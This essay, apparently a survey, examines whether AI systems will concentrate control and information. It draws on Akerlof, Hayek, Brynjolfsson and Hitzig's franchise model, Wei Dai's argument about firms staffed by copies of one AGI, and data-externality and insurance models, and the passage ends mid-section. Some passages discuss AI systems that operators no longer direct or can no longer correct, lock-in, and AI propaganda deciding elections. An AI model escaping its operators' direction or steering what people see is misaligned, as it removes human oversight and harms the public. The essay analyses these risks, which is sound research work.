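# Centralised control and unequal information in an environment shared by humans and AI systems

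## The claim and the terms it uses

A society's information environment consists of the channels, people and AI systems through which it produces, passes on and uses information. AI systems now handle a growing share of this activity. A person can ask an assistant for the morning's news, have it draft a post for a neighbourhood forum, and let it bargain with a stranger over a second-hand desk. The company that runs the assistant is then an intermediary between that person and the journalists, the neighbours and the seller, who may also be using an assistant, quite possibly the same one. The company's staff can change how the assistant selects news, words posts and bargains, and they may hold records of all three, whereas the person sees only their own conversations.

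Some researchers and writers fear that arrangements like this will together create a society run from a few centres that know far more about everyone else than anyone knows about them. Many also think that structural forces push large systems in this direction even if nobody plans it. They use "structural force" to mean a pressure that comes from the shape of a system and the way it grows, and that affects well-meaning people as much as schemers.

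The assistant in the example is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, such as posting, searching or bargaining, for a person or organisation. Its operator is the company, government or other body that trains or runs it and can change its behaviour. Centralised control means that one or a few parties can decide what most others see, say or do through the shared channels. Even an operator with a very large audience has little control if its users would leave as soon as it began to slant the news.

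Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a document for the engineers who design internet protocols, uses a different definition. It counts a function as centralised when one party or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" it. Under that definition, the exclusive ability to watch a function is enough to make it centralised. It is safer to treat watching and deciding separately, since a party may be able to do one without the other.

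*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that a person is in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control is a matter of degree, and people can lose it without anybody gaining it. Suppose assistants flood the neighbourhood forum with so many posts that the neighbours can no longer organise anything there. The neighbours have lost some control, which is a real harm, but it is not centralised control because no central party has gained what they lost.

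Informational asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship knows things relevant to it that the other does not. Economists' standard example is the used car, which comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). Someone who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is sound, but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. In Akerlof's numerical version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2 and is worth only 3*p*/4 to the buyer. At a price of 1, for example, the buyer would get a car worth 0.75 on average. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw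 them and average quality falls too, so nobody trades. If neither side could tell the cars apart, they would trade at some price between 1 and 1.5. The market therefore fails because only one side knows the quality, not because of ignorance as such.

The example also shows that knowing more does not always give a party more power. The owner of a good car knows more about it than the buyer does, but she is worse off because she cannot prove what she knows. The better-informed party can also be the smaller one. In Akerlof's next case, medical insurance, applicants can judge their own health better than the company can. An AI operator's advantage differs because much of what it knows is about the other party, including what that person wants and what tends to persuade them.

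Akerlof also noticed that correcting asymmetry can concentrate power. The institutions that can arise to correct it, such as merchants who can recognise a good car and guarantee it, are by nature larger than the people they serve. An assistant that checks whether the desk's seller is honest provides the same kind of service, and it also makes its user more dependent on its operator.

### The chain of four steps

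The feared outcome needs four things to happen:

1. As the network grows, a few members become hubs, that is, members with far more connections than most others.
2. The hubs gain control over what others do through them.
3. Information flows to the hubs faster than it flows back.
4. The resulting state resists correction.

There is a plausible mechanism behind each of these, and each can fail while others hold.

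Hubs form when newcomers connect to members who already have many connections, which network scientists call preferential attachment. Data can also help a hub attract users. Nottingham points out that a central provider can use what it learns from its users to improve its service while denying competitors the same data. The process need not end with a single hub, though. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected several competing hubs, and imbalances that shrink as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman (2019), who describe this view in *Weaponized Interdependence*, a study of how states exploit economic networks, think the imbalances last.

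Whether a hub has control depends largely on what its users can do about it. Cloud computing and mobile telephony have very large providers, but Nottingham observes that customers can often switch or use two at once. In email, control arose without anybody designing it. The protocol lets anyone run a mail server, but the fight against spam made running one laborious, so many people handed the job to specialists. Now a large provider whose filters reject a small provider's mail does it serious harm, and the small provider has little recourse. The internet's domain name system has a hub that is deliberately restrained. The system needs a single authoritative root to work at all, and ICANN, the body that manages it, shares decisions among many interested groups so that no single party can exploit the position. Some people reject that arrangement as illegitimate.

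One-sided information can appear without control. Farrell and Newman distinguish a "panopticon" effect, where a state with authority over a hub uses it to watch others, from a "chokepoint" effect, where the state uses it to cut others off. They judged that the United States and its allies, so long as they agreed, could do both through the messaging network that banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, by contrast, they judged that the United States could require hubs to hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to require them to exclude other countries. Control can also appear without one-sided information. For example, a censor can close a forum without knowing who uses it or what they think. Some knowledge may never reach a centre, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued about the local knowledge on which prices depend.

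Control and information could also reinforce each other, which gives the chain much of its force. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Better sensing improves intervention. For example, an operator with records of a million bargains can work out which phrases lead buyers to settle. Intervention also improves sensing, because a party that sets the terms of a channel can require people to log in and can test two versions of a message on different users. That party can also choose how much of this to publish, and outsiders learn little from any of it.

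Suppose one extra unit of information yields *a* units of control, and one unit of control yields *b* units of further information. Each trip round the loop then adds *ab* times the previous addition, starting from the initial advantage. If *ab* is greater than 1, the advantage keeps growing. If *ab* is 0.5, the additions halve each time, and the advantage levels off at twice its starting size. Showing that the feedback exists therefore doesn't show that the advantage will keep growing, and believers and sceptics can agree on the mechanism while disagreeing about its strength. The feedback could weaken if an operator learns less from the millionth record than from the thousandth, if a law forces disclosure or limits what operators keep, or if people change their behaviour once they know that someone is studying it.

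Resistance to correction is the hardest part to establish. The worry is that people who might object would have to learn of the problem, and organise against it, through the same centrally controlled channels. In the most extreme scenarios, known as lock-in, people living under an arrangement can no longer change it. Chin and colleagues list the inability to change goals among the ways of losing control, and a society that could still pursue its old aims but no longer revise them would fit that description. Yet large companies do lose customers, and courts and legislatures do sometimes act. A durable arrangement also need not be disastrous. The domain name root has lasted for decades, and most people never have cause to think about it. Whether a durable concentration of control would be catastrophic depends on what the controller does with it, which the chain alone does not establish.

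### Who might be in control

The controller could be a company, a state, or a set of AI systems that their operators no longer direct. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) similarly counts the people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems as four separate actors in society. Its reason for including the AI systems is that they already screen job applicants, decide on loans and select what people read with little human involvement. The paper states that this is a claim about function and implies nothing about consciousness or personhood.

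Their category is wider than the one that matters for centralised control. If an operator can change a system's criteria within days, the operator still holds the control, even if the system rejects job applicants all day with no human watching and may seem to be an independent actor. AI systems become a separate kind of controller only when the operator has lost the ability to change them, or formally keeps it but can no longer tell when to use it.

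The possible remedies depend on who holds control. Users can leave a company if they have an alternative, and a government can regulate it or break it up. A state can compel people in ways a company cannot, and it may be the body that would otherwise do the regulating. State and corporate control can also combine. In Farrell and Newman's account, states get their leverage through private firms that are central to a network and subject to those states' laws. If AI systems that nobody directs held control, neither competition nor an election would remove them, and an operator's promises would give little assurance.

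### Where the claim comes from

The idea that a computer could give its owner both superior information and control over other people is about as old as the electronic computer. On 28 December 1948, the Dominican friar Père Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's book on communication and control in animals and machines, in *Le Monde*. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, treats the review as a dystopia from the birth of computing. Dubarle imagined a governing machine that would gather data on production, markets and public opinion and calculate how events were likely to unfold. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player at every level and the only co-ordinator of everyone's partial decisions. It could then offer the other players a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation without using violence, because the result would follow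 from the game itself.

Dubarle had doubts about it too. Human affairs, he wrote, resemble games whose rules change while people play them, and he pointed to the failure of the Gallup poll in the American election of 1948. He thought such a system could be stable only if a mass of players were ignorant enough for a skilled one to exploit, or if people had enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a privileged few. Wiener quoted all this at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and replied that the machine was far too crude to be frightening as a ruler in its own right. He saw the danger in a person or group using such machines to increase their control over everybody else. He dismissed the autonomous machine because of the state of the technology around 1950, so that part of his judgement needs fresh argument today.

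The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a commercial version of the claim in *The Local-Global Flip, or, "The Lanier Effect"* (2011). He argued that whoever uses a network to concentrate information also concentrates power, and that the first to do so becomes very hard to displace. His example was Walmart, which gathered information about what suppliers could make and move, and what shoppers would buy, until leaving its system became a risk for everyone in it. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he called the centre of such a network a "siren server", which he described as an elite computer, or a co-ordinated collection of computers, with "extreme information asymmetry" among its traits. Lustig's *Siren Servers* quotes passages from the book in which Lanier puts national intelligence agencies and financial schemes in the same class as the Silicon Valley companies.

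The name refers to seduction. In an interview with the journalist Scott Lucas the same year, Lanier said that the owner of the most powerful computer on a network would become the most powerful person, "whether they plan to be or not". He cited the classified-advertising site Craigslist as proof that this doesn't require malice. Its founder was a kind man who had chosen to stay small, but the site was still destroying newspapers' revenues. Lanier told the business-school journal Knowledge at Wharton that Silicon Valley had rediscovered Wiener's old ideas, and that lock-in on networks persists.

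Lanier's account includes hubs, power, one-sided knowledge and persistence, but his conclusion was milder than the one people now draw from them. He was mainly concerned that ordinary people supply the data while the server's owner collects the income. He thought that different network designs would spread rewards quite differently. In the chapter excerpted in *Share the Digital Wealth* (Dyson and Lanier), he wrote that the choice between centralising influence and leaving it close to the people who create the value will remain open whatever technologies arrive. He also expected the big computers to fail at some point, because statistical prediction breaks down when the underlying causes change, as it had for the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Lanier therefore describes the mechanism well but gives little support to the idea that it cannot be stopped. He argued mostly from examples,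 which cannot show how often the mechanism fails.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The claim predicts a situation that nobody can observe yet, so the evidence for it has to be indirect. Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the chain.

A theorist can prove that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. Such a proof is useful because a model can expose a condition that an argument in words may hide, such as the requirement above that *ab* exceed 1, but it does not show whether the assumptions hold. Akerlof, for example, said that he picked the car market because it was concrete and easy to understand, not because it was important or realistic.

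Historians' work is the best available evidence on whether concentrations last, because it covers what became of earlier networks over decades, including who broke them up and how. But the cases are few, and people tend to remember the networks that grew large. None of those networks had members that could hold millions of private conversations at once.

Experimenters can identify causes by changing one thing at a time, such as the ability of the agent that bargains for one side, but their experiments are limited in scale. A study that lasts an afternoon, with stakes that the researchers set, can show that an AI system is able to shift opinions or prices, but not that an operator would choose to use it that way or that the effect would survive competitors, regulators and users who have grown wary.

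Observers of deployed systems can study real users with real stakes, but they see mostly what operators let them see. If operators do know much more than outsiders, outsiders will have trouble documenting that imbalance, and their failure to find abuse is weaker evidence of its absence than it would be in a more open industry. A single proven case of interference shows that an operator had the means to interfere and used them once, but it doesn't show whether the whole system is moving in that direction.

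There is no track record for catastrophe, so the only evidence is scenario arguments and expert judgement. A survey measures what informed people believe, but a hundred respondents who have all read the same few arguments provide far fewer than a hundred independent opinions. Their reasons are usually more useful than their averages, because a reason concerns a specific step in the scenario that others can check.

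## Economic models of where decisions are made

Economists have argued for a century about whether a single authority could run an economy well, and much of the argument concerns what it could know. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market price, and a planner cannot work out whether a tonne of steel is worth more in a bridge or in a tractor. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. Lange's board would do this by trial and error, raising a price after a shortage and lowering it after a surplus. Fernández Salguero (2026) points out in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* that this procedure was already a kind of algorithm.

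Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought that arguments of this kind skipped the hard part, which is getting the relevant facts to the planner. A planner who had them all could find the best use of resources by logic alone. But the facts exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people, and nobody can hand them all to a single mind. Hayek accepted that a committee of experts might command most scientific knowledge, but his argument concerned "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of a shipper who makes his living by filling half-empty steamers. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central office, because they lump together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Hayek believed that economic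 problems arise only because things change, so a plan based on last month's figures would miss most of the facts that matter.

Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide. That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that the price system provides this information. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. People who use tin then economise on it, switch to substitutes or look for new supplies, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

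Hayek asked whether it is easier to bring all the useful knowledge to a centre or to give separate people the little extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together, and his conclusion depends on the answer. That answer could change with the technology for recording, sending and analysing information.

### A model of headquarters and local managers

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how powerful AI would change where decisions are made. One of its examples is a café franchise with a headquarters and two local managers. Each café has physical assets, such as a shop and ovens, which either its manager or headquarters can own. The parties first agree on who owns what. Each then makes an investment that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the surplus, or the gain from their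 work.

A manager makes all the effort herself but has to share what it earns, so she tends to put in too little. Ownership affects how much effort she makes because it determines what she could earn if negotiations with headquarters failed. She could carry on alone and still earn money from her knowledge of local tastes only if she owned the ovens.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the surplus by the Shapley value, a standard rule that gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join the business. They assume that the two managers cannot work together without headquarters. In half of the orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone. In a third she joins last, and in the remaining sixth she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. Her incentive to invest is therefore half of what her extra effort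 yields when she works alone, plus a third of what it yields when all three work together, plus a sixth of what it yields when she works with headquarters only.

Two numbers describe the business. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which her effort's yield rises when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together instead of one café's. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the yield, from 0 to 1, that she could achieve without headquarters.

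A little extra effort by a manager yields *v* when she works with headquarters and one café. The part of her incentive that comes from all three working together is the same whoever owns the ovens. The rest is λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns them and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if she owns hers, so central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Headquarters' own incentive is also stronger when it owns the ovens. Above this threshold, therefore, everyone invests more and central ownership yields the larger surplus, which is the model's first proposition. For example, if a manager could achieve a fifth of the yield alone (α = 0.2), coordination would have to multiply the yield by more than 1.6.

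The second proposition formalises Hayek's argument. Suppose a café is useless to anyone who lacks its manager's local knowledge, and she cannot transfer that knowledge. When headquarters works with only one manager, the other café's ovens are then worthless even if headquarters owns them, so the coordination gain no longer affects the comparison between central and local ownership. Headquarters has the same incentive in both cases. The managers have a stronger incentive if they own their ovens, because they keep their fallback, so local ownership yields the larger surplus.

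AI changes the result by turning local knowledge into alienable information, which can be separated from the person who holds it and transferred to someone else. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe software that digitises old records, systems that learn a skill from recordings of people at work, and models that find patterns no person could have found. A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Walmart's headquarters can now find such habits by running machine learning on till records. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the ovens, the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again.

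Headquarters may have all the facts but be unable to process them all. The third proposition therefore covers a business with N similar units, of which headquarters can process only K, and coordination gains arise only in those K. Central ownership then yields more if λ exceeds (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With ten cafés and α = 0.2, if headquarters can process only two cafés, coordination must multiply the yield of local effort by more than about 6.2, which few businesses could achieve. If it can process all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24. AI that raises K could therefore make central ownership yield more than local ownership, even if the business itself stays the same.

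Both conditions on λ are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can still be better below the threshold, for example if headquarters' own investment matters much more than the managers'. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give no estimates of λ or α for any industry, so the model gives the direction of AI's effect but not how close a real business is to the point where the better arrangement changes. The model ranks arrangements by total surplus, regardless of who receives it, and a manager who loses her ovens has less to bargain with even if the chain earns more.

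### Evidence from shops and factories

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence comes mostly from American retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs Fields Cookies ran an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. It gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 a system generated each store's replenishment orders automatically. Central managers decided what each store would stock and how much.

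Independent shops declined over the same period. Businesses with a single shop fell from about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 to about a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' share of the sector rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% by the mid-2020s.

These cases fit the model, but most of them predate capable AI. The figures for single-shop businesses end fifteen years before ChatGPT, and the Mrs Fields program could only follow rules that someone had written down. The evidence comes from satellites, tills and databases. It supports the idea that cheaper communication and processing move decisions to the centre, but it cannot show whether AI will capture the kinds of knowledge that those systems could not record. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves caution that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

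National concentration is also an imperfect measure of lost choice. Most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas. A chain that opens in a new town raises the national figure even if shoppers there now have one more shop to choose from.

In *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, Labro, Lang and Omartian used US Census Bureau data on more than 25,000 manufacturing plants to follow the spread of predictive analytics, software that forecasts outcomes from past data, between 2010 and 2015. Headquarters generally decided what data to gather, and this was associated with less delegation of decisions to the plants. This is a correlation, and firms that already preferred tight control may have bought more software. Use was heaviest in stable industries, as Hayek would have expected, since forecasts from past data help least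 where conditions keep changing.

### Forces that keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several forces that work against centralisation. Signals take time to travel, so a trading program may need to run near the exchange, and a rover on Mars has to steer itself. AI systems learn best from common cases and can fail on rare ones. Competition law can block mergers, privacy law can prevent a company from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. People may also prefer a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to matter in a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, but the legal limits and people's preferences do not automatically weaken with that improvement.

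Delay is a weaker safeguard against central control than it seems, because an operator that can change a system's criteria still controls it. A café chain, for example, could put a copy of its AI system in every shop. Each copy would respond immediately to local conditions, while headquarters would set the criteria for all of them. Hayek's man on the spot needed some independence because he could not pass his knowledge to the centre. If the centre can instead put its own decision-maker where the knowledge is, a business can combine local decisions with central control.

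Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that machines may multiply the contingencies that somebody has to consider. In the third proposition, N would then grow along with K. Because the threshold depends mainly on the ratio between them, even a large increase in processing power might leave it almost unchanged.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the model, the economist Avi Goldfarb thinks that AI could have the opposite effect. He observes that much tacit knowledge is already at headquarters. In a café franchise, the people who understand marketing and supply chains work at head office, while much of the local work follows a manual. If AI makes head office's knowledge transferable, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also expects access to spread quickly. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65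 had used generative AI.

In the model, this argument means that AI raises α as well as K. With ten cafés and a headquarters that can process them all, raising α from 0.2 to its maximum of 1 moves the threshold from about 1.24 to about 2.2, so a business in which coordination adds 50% would no longer meet it. But the threshold is still far below the 6.2 that applied when headquarters could handle only two cafés. In this example, the growth of central processing outweighs even complete local autonomy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, and think that strong interdependence would still favour the centre. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much coordination is worth, which nobody in the exchange has measured.

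Goldfarb's other examples are online platforms such as Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, where many small sellers use sophisticated shared tools and make their own business decisions. These platforms are good examples of decentralised ownership. The platform's owner can change the rules every seller has to follow, so whether control is also decentralised depends on how easily a seller could leave.

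### From one firm to a whole society

Hayek was writing about whole economies, which differ from a café chain in important ways. The parties in the model agree to the arrangement, and a manager who dislikes it can in practice find another employer. Headquarters also buys flour at a market price and loses customers if it plans badly, whereas a planner for a whole society would have no such outside check. Goldfarb doubts that the model supports conclusions about socialism, and adds that anyone who accepts them should find the opposite conclusion, a new era of democratic capitalism, just as credible.

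Hayek's defenders say that a planner would also lack new knowledge. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes this point in a newspaper column (2023), where he reads Hayek as concerned as much with how an economy creates information as with how it uses what already exists. The Cosmos Institute's essay *AI won't fix central planning* develops the idea in reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Nobody knows whether a new product will sell until someone risks money on it, so before then the knowledge does not exist for any computer to collect. In 1979 Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched the Walkman although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record.

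That example supports only part of the case. Morita ran a large company and overruled nearly everyone below him, so the decision was hardly decentralised. The market contributed by testing his guess. A central authority that ran many trials and honestly recorded the failures could gain some of the same knowledge, though it would lack rivals with an interest in proving it wrong.

The essay is more persuasive on the history. Lange eventually called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and said a computer could replace it by solving the equations in under half a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network to plan the Soviet economy, but the authorities were put off by the cost and never built it. Earlier enthusiasts overestimated what computers could do for planners. But a reader who replied to the Cosmos Institute pointed out that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's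 claim does not require total planning. A society could become far more centralised than it is today and still leave many decisions to markets.

Computer simulations do little to settle the matter. Fernández Salguero compared a simulated planner with simulated markets in artificial economies with 150 sectors. The planner did better in every economy, with an average welfare loss of about 0.10 in the ten main test economies, compared with 0.27 for the better of the two markets. He explained why this does not show that planning works better. The planner knew which industries supplied which others, while the simulated firms did not use that information. In a typical run, about 41% of sectors had no firms, and the program set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. Hayek complained that economists who give all the facts to one mind "assume the problem away", and a simulation can make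 the same assumption.

Applied to society, the model can't show how many centres there would be, because it contains only one headquarters. Four chains that each run their shops centrally still have to compete for customers. Hayek called monopoly the halfway house between central planning and competition, and said that few people like it when they see it. Goldfarb expects competition between several AI models, especially open ones, to limit any developer's power. Acemoglu is less confident, because control of data makes it hard for new companies to enter, and he finds it easy to imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig share some of this concern, noting that large firms can lobby more effectively and that those which also select and summarise information become gatekeepers of public debate. They think the political danger depends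 more on whether anyone can hold the centre to account than on centralisation itself.

### Companies staffed by copies of one AI

The AI researcher Wei Dai reached a stronger conclusion by asking why companies stop growing. Large companies have economies of scale, such as spreading a fixed cost over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, largely because they have different aims. This creates what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which the person who wants a job done must spend money on incentives and supervision for the person doing it. At some size, these coordination costs cancel the gains from further growth.

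Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work as generally as people can, would remove most of these costs. If every worker were an AI system that faithfully served the chief executive's intentions, nobody would need to supervise or reward them. With the same aims, they could also share private information honestly, which would avoid the problem of Akerlof's car owner, who could not prove that her car was sound. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy. He thought some countries might foresee this, nationalise everything, put it under one AGI and outcompete the rest.

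In the comments, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned several steps of the argument. In his experience, people at large companies shared the company's aims but could not easily understand its huge and complicated plan. Communicating such a plan remains difficult even when workers are perfectly loyal. Dai answered that a company could run its divisions almost as separate firms, with a chief executive who looks for the rare cases where coordination is worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat doubtful, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

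Shah also thought that competition law would stop companies from growing without limit. He was more worried about governments, especially one whose AI-written propaganda was good enough to win every election regardless of how it governed. Dai replied that countries that resisted centralisation would fall behind those that embraced it. Shah objected that countries face less pressure than companies to copy more efficient rivals, because a less efficient country does not disappear as a bankrupt company does. Dai acknowledged that he was predicting the future from theory, as many Western intellectuals had when they supported central planning because theory suggested that it would outperform markets.

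His argument holds only if the copies share their overseer's aims. A company that achieved this would face another danger, because identical workers make the same mistakes. The argument also does not show that one centre would dominate. If many countries had similar AI systems, each could centralise its own economy, leaving several centralised states watching one another. For one centre to dominate, it would need another advantage, such as much better AI than anyone else had.

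### What a centre still cannot see

*AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, is more sceptical about how much a central authority could know. It groups AI models with markets and bureaucracies because all of them simplify a complicated world. A price reduces everything that affects the supply of tin to one number, a census form reduces a household to a few categories, and a language model is a statistical summary of an enormous amount of text. Every such summary omits something, which helps some people and hurts others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade. The farmers who had sold them the good grain lost out, but found it hard to explain how.

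The essay accepts that AI can ease Hayek's problem. A language model can combine files from an office in Nebraska with statistics from Florida, which a large organisation would otherwise never put together. But the essay identifies obstacles that more capable models might not remove. Officials whose careers depend on a report have reason to distort the information that goes into it. Chinese provincial officials have manipulated economic statistics for this reason, and they could just as well write documents to mislead a model that summarises their work. Governments also pursue aims that no common scale can measure. In the Second World War the American War Production Board had to weigh military against civilian needs, and faster calculation does not reveal the right balance between them. The essay tentatively predicts that bureaucracies equipped with language models will be harder to control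 than either their critics or their supporters expect. It adds that small, cheap models would favour a less centralised economy if they could do much of the work of large ones.

However, a central authority's poor information does little to protect the people under it. In Maoist China, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on the false figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Acemoglu cites the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, which killed five million people, as the opposite case. Stalin had the information he needed and used it to extract as much grain as possible. Hayek's problem makes central control wasteful and sometimes deadly but does not prevent it, since both governments could seize the harvest whether or not they knew its size.

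## Economic models of who knows what about whom

Hayek's planner lacked knowledge of circumstances, such as which steamers were sailing half empty. Anyone who wanted to run a society through its information channels would also need to know what each person wants, fears and can afford. Such personal knowledge is easier to gather in one respect, because whoever operates the channels can learn a good deal about people who have never told them anything.

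### What one person's data reveals about another

People resemble their friends, relatives and neighbours, so data about one person also reveals something about the others. If two people's traits correlate at 0.8, learning one exactly removes 64% (0.8 squared) of the variance in the other, and the typical error in guessing it falls by 40%. A data externality is what one person's data reveals about people who did not share theirs. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, worked out how data externalities affect the price of data.

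In their two-person example, a platform offers to buy data from two users, Anna and Ben. The data is noisy, so Anna's data removes only half of the platform's uncertainty about her trait, measured as variance. If the users' traits have a correlation of 0.8, Ben's data removes 32% of the uncertainty about Anna, and the two users' data together removes about 60%. Once Ben has sold his data, Anna loses only another 28 percentage points of privacy by selling hers, instead of 50, so she will accept a little over half the price she would otherwise require. The same is true for Ben once Anna has sold.

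Suppose the platform gains 1 from learning a trait exactly, and Anna and Ben each value keeping theirs private at 2, so no sale should happen. But the platform can offer each of them 0.55, which just covers the extra privacy each loses by selling when the other sells too. It gains about 1.19 from the two traits and pays out 1.10. Anna and Ben each lose privacy worth 1.19 and end up 0.64 worse off, but neither can do better by refusing alone. If both refused, both would be better off, and neither would then sell for less than 1, so this outcome is also stable at a price of 0.55. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets whichever stable outcome it prefers. At correlations above about 0.85, the platform pays less in total for both people's data than it would for one person's.

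People who hardly mind sharing their data can also expose people who mind a great deal. Another example has two groups of ten people. Members of the first value their privacy at 0.9, slightly less than the platform's gain, so they always sell their data. If members of the second value theirs at 5, a correlation of just 0.08 between members of different groups is enough for the data market to do more harm than good, according to a condition that Acemoglu and colleagues derive.

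In this model, even people who care a lot about privacy sell their data cheaply. A low price is therefore poor evidence that people care little about privacy, although some economists interpret people's willingness to give data away for free that way. A low price doesn't prove harm either. When everyone values privacy at less than the platform's gain, sharing is efficient, though the platform keeps most of the benefit. Whether sharing is efficient or harmful in practice depends on how much people value privacy, which the model does not estimate.

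Competition between platforms does not raise the price of data to a proper level, and can make matters worse. Acemoglu and colleagues favour a mediator who transforms each person's data before the platform receives it, so that it no longer correlates with anyone else's.

### Knowing what a customer's facts imply

In Akerlof's example of medical insurance, applicants know their own health better than the insurer does. Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez (2026), in *Inverse selection*, study the case where the insurer has the better statistics. The customer still has private information, such as whether his habits are disciplined or indulgent. Nobody knows whether he has a certain hidden physical vulnerability, but the insurer knows from its records how habits and vulnerability are correlated in the population.

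Suppose a disciplined person without the vulnerability costs $1,000 a year to insure, indulgent habits add $1,000, and the vulnerability adds $2,000. Half the population has indulgent habits, and half has the vulnerability. If the two are unrelated, disciplined people cost $2,000 on average and indulgent people $3,000. If they correlate at −0.8, most disciplined people are vulnerable and most indulgent people are not, so the averages are $2,800 and $2,200. In both cases the customer knows his habits, but only the insurer knows whether they make him a good or bad risk. At a correlation of −0.5, both groups cost $2,500 on average, so knowing his habits doesn't help the customer negotiate.

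The insurer would like to tailor its contracts to the true correlation, but a shrewd customer could infer the correlation from the contracts on offer. Its best policy is to offer the same contract across a range of correlations, with the range chosen so that the customer's best guess is exactly the correlation at which his private knowledge is useless. Outside that range, the insurer reveals what it knows and charges different customers different prices. If customers believe whatever it tells them, it does even better by reporting roughly the opposite of the truth and selling generous cover at a high price to the people least likely to claim.

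In Brunnermeier and colleagues' model, competition from ordinary insurers without the data benefits both customers and society as a whole. A customer can switch to a rival insurer when one firm uses its statistics against him, whereas competition between platforms doesn't stop Ben's data from revealing Anna's. Forcing the insurer to publish its statistics also helps customers, but it lowers the total gains from trade. The insurer's advantage also depends on its ability to commit in advance to what it will reveal. In later work in progress, Brunnermeier and colleagues find that without this commitment the insurer gains much less from customers who draw perfect inferences.

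An operator that keeps records of its conversations with users has a further advantage over them. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, point out that both parties had the information at first. The user then forgets most of it, while the operator can search years of exchanges and combine remarks from different parts of her life. If she disputes a refused loan, the operator can quote what she said, but she has no record of her own to cite. Between people, both sides forget, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. Dorri and Zwick expect that someone who knows the system keeps everything she says may begin to censor herself, even if the operator never misuses the record.

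They have no data and present this as propositions for others to test. They also expect some people to welcome the record as an aid to their own memory. Their remedies include systems designed to forget, barriers between different areas of life, and equal access to the records. Equal access would settle the loan dispute but do little about inverse selection, because a person cannot learn from their own conversations alone how people who say such things usually behave. That requires everybody else's conversations too.

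### Asymmetric understanding

In all these cases the better-informed party could in principle explain what it knows. The insurer could state the correlation, and the customer would understand it. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, asks what would happen if that stopped being true. He wrote it for the central bankers' symposium at Jackson Hole and presents it as a speculative study of an adverse scenario. He thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh the dangers.

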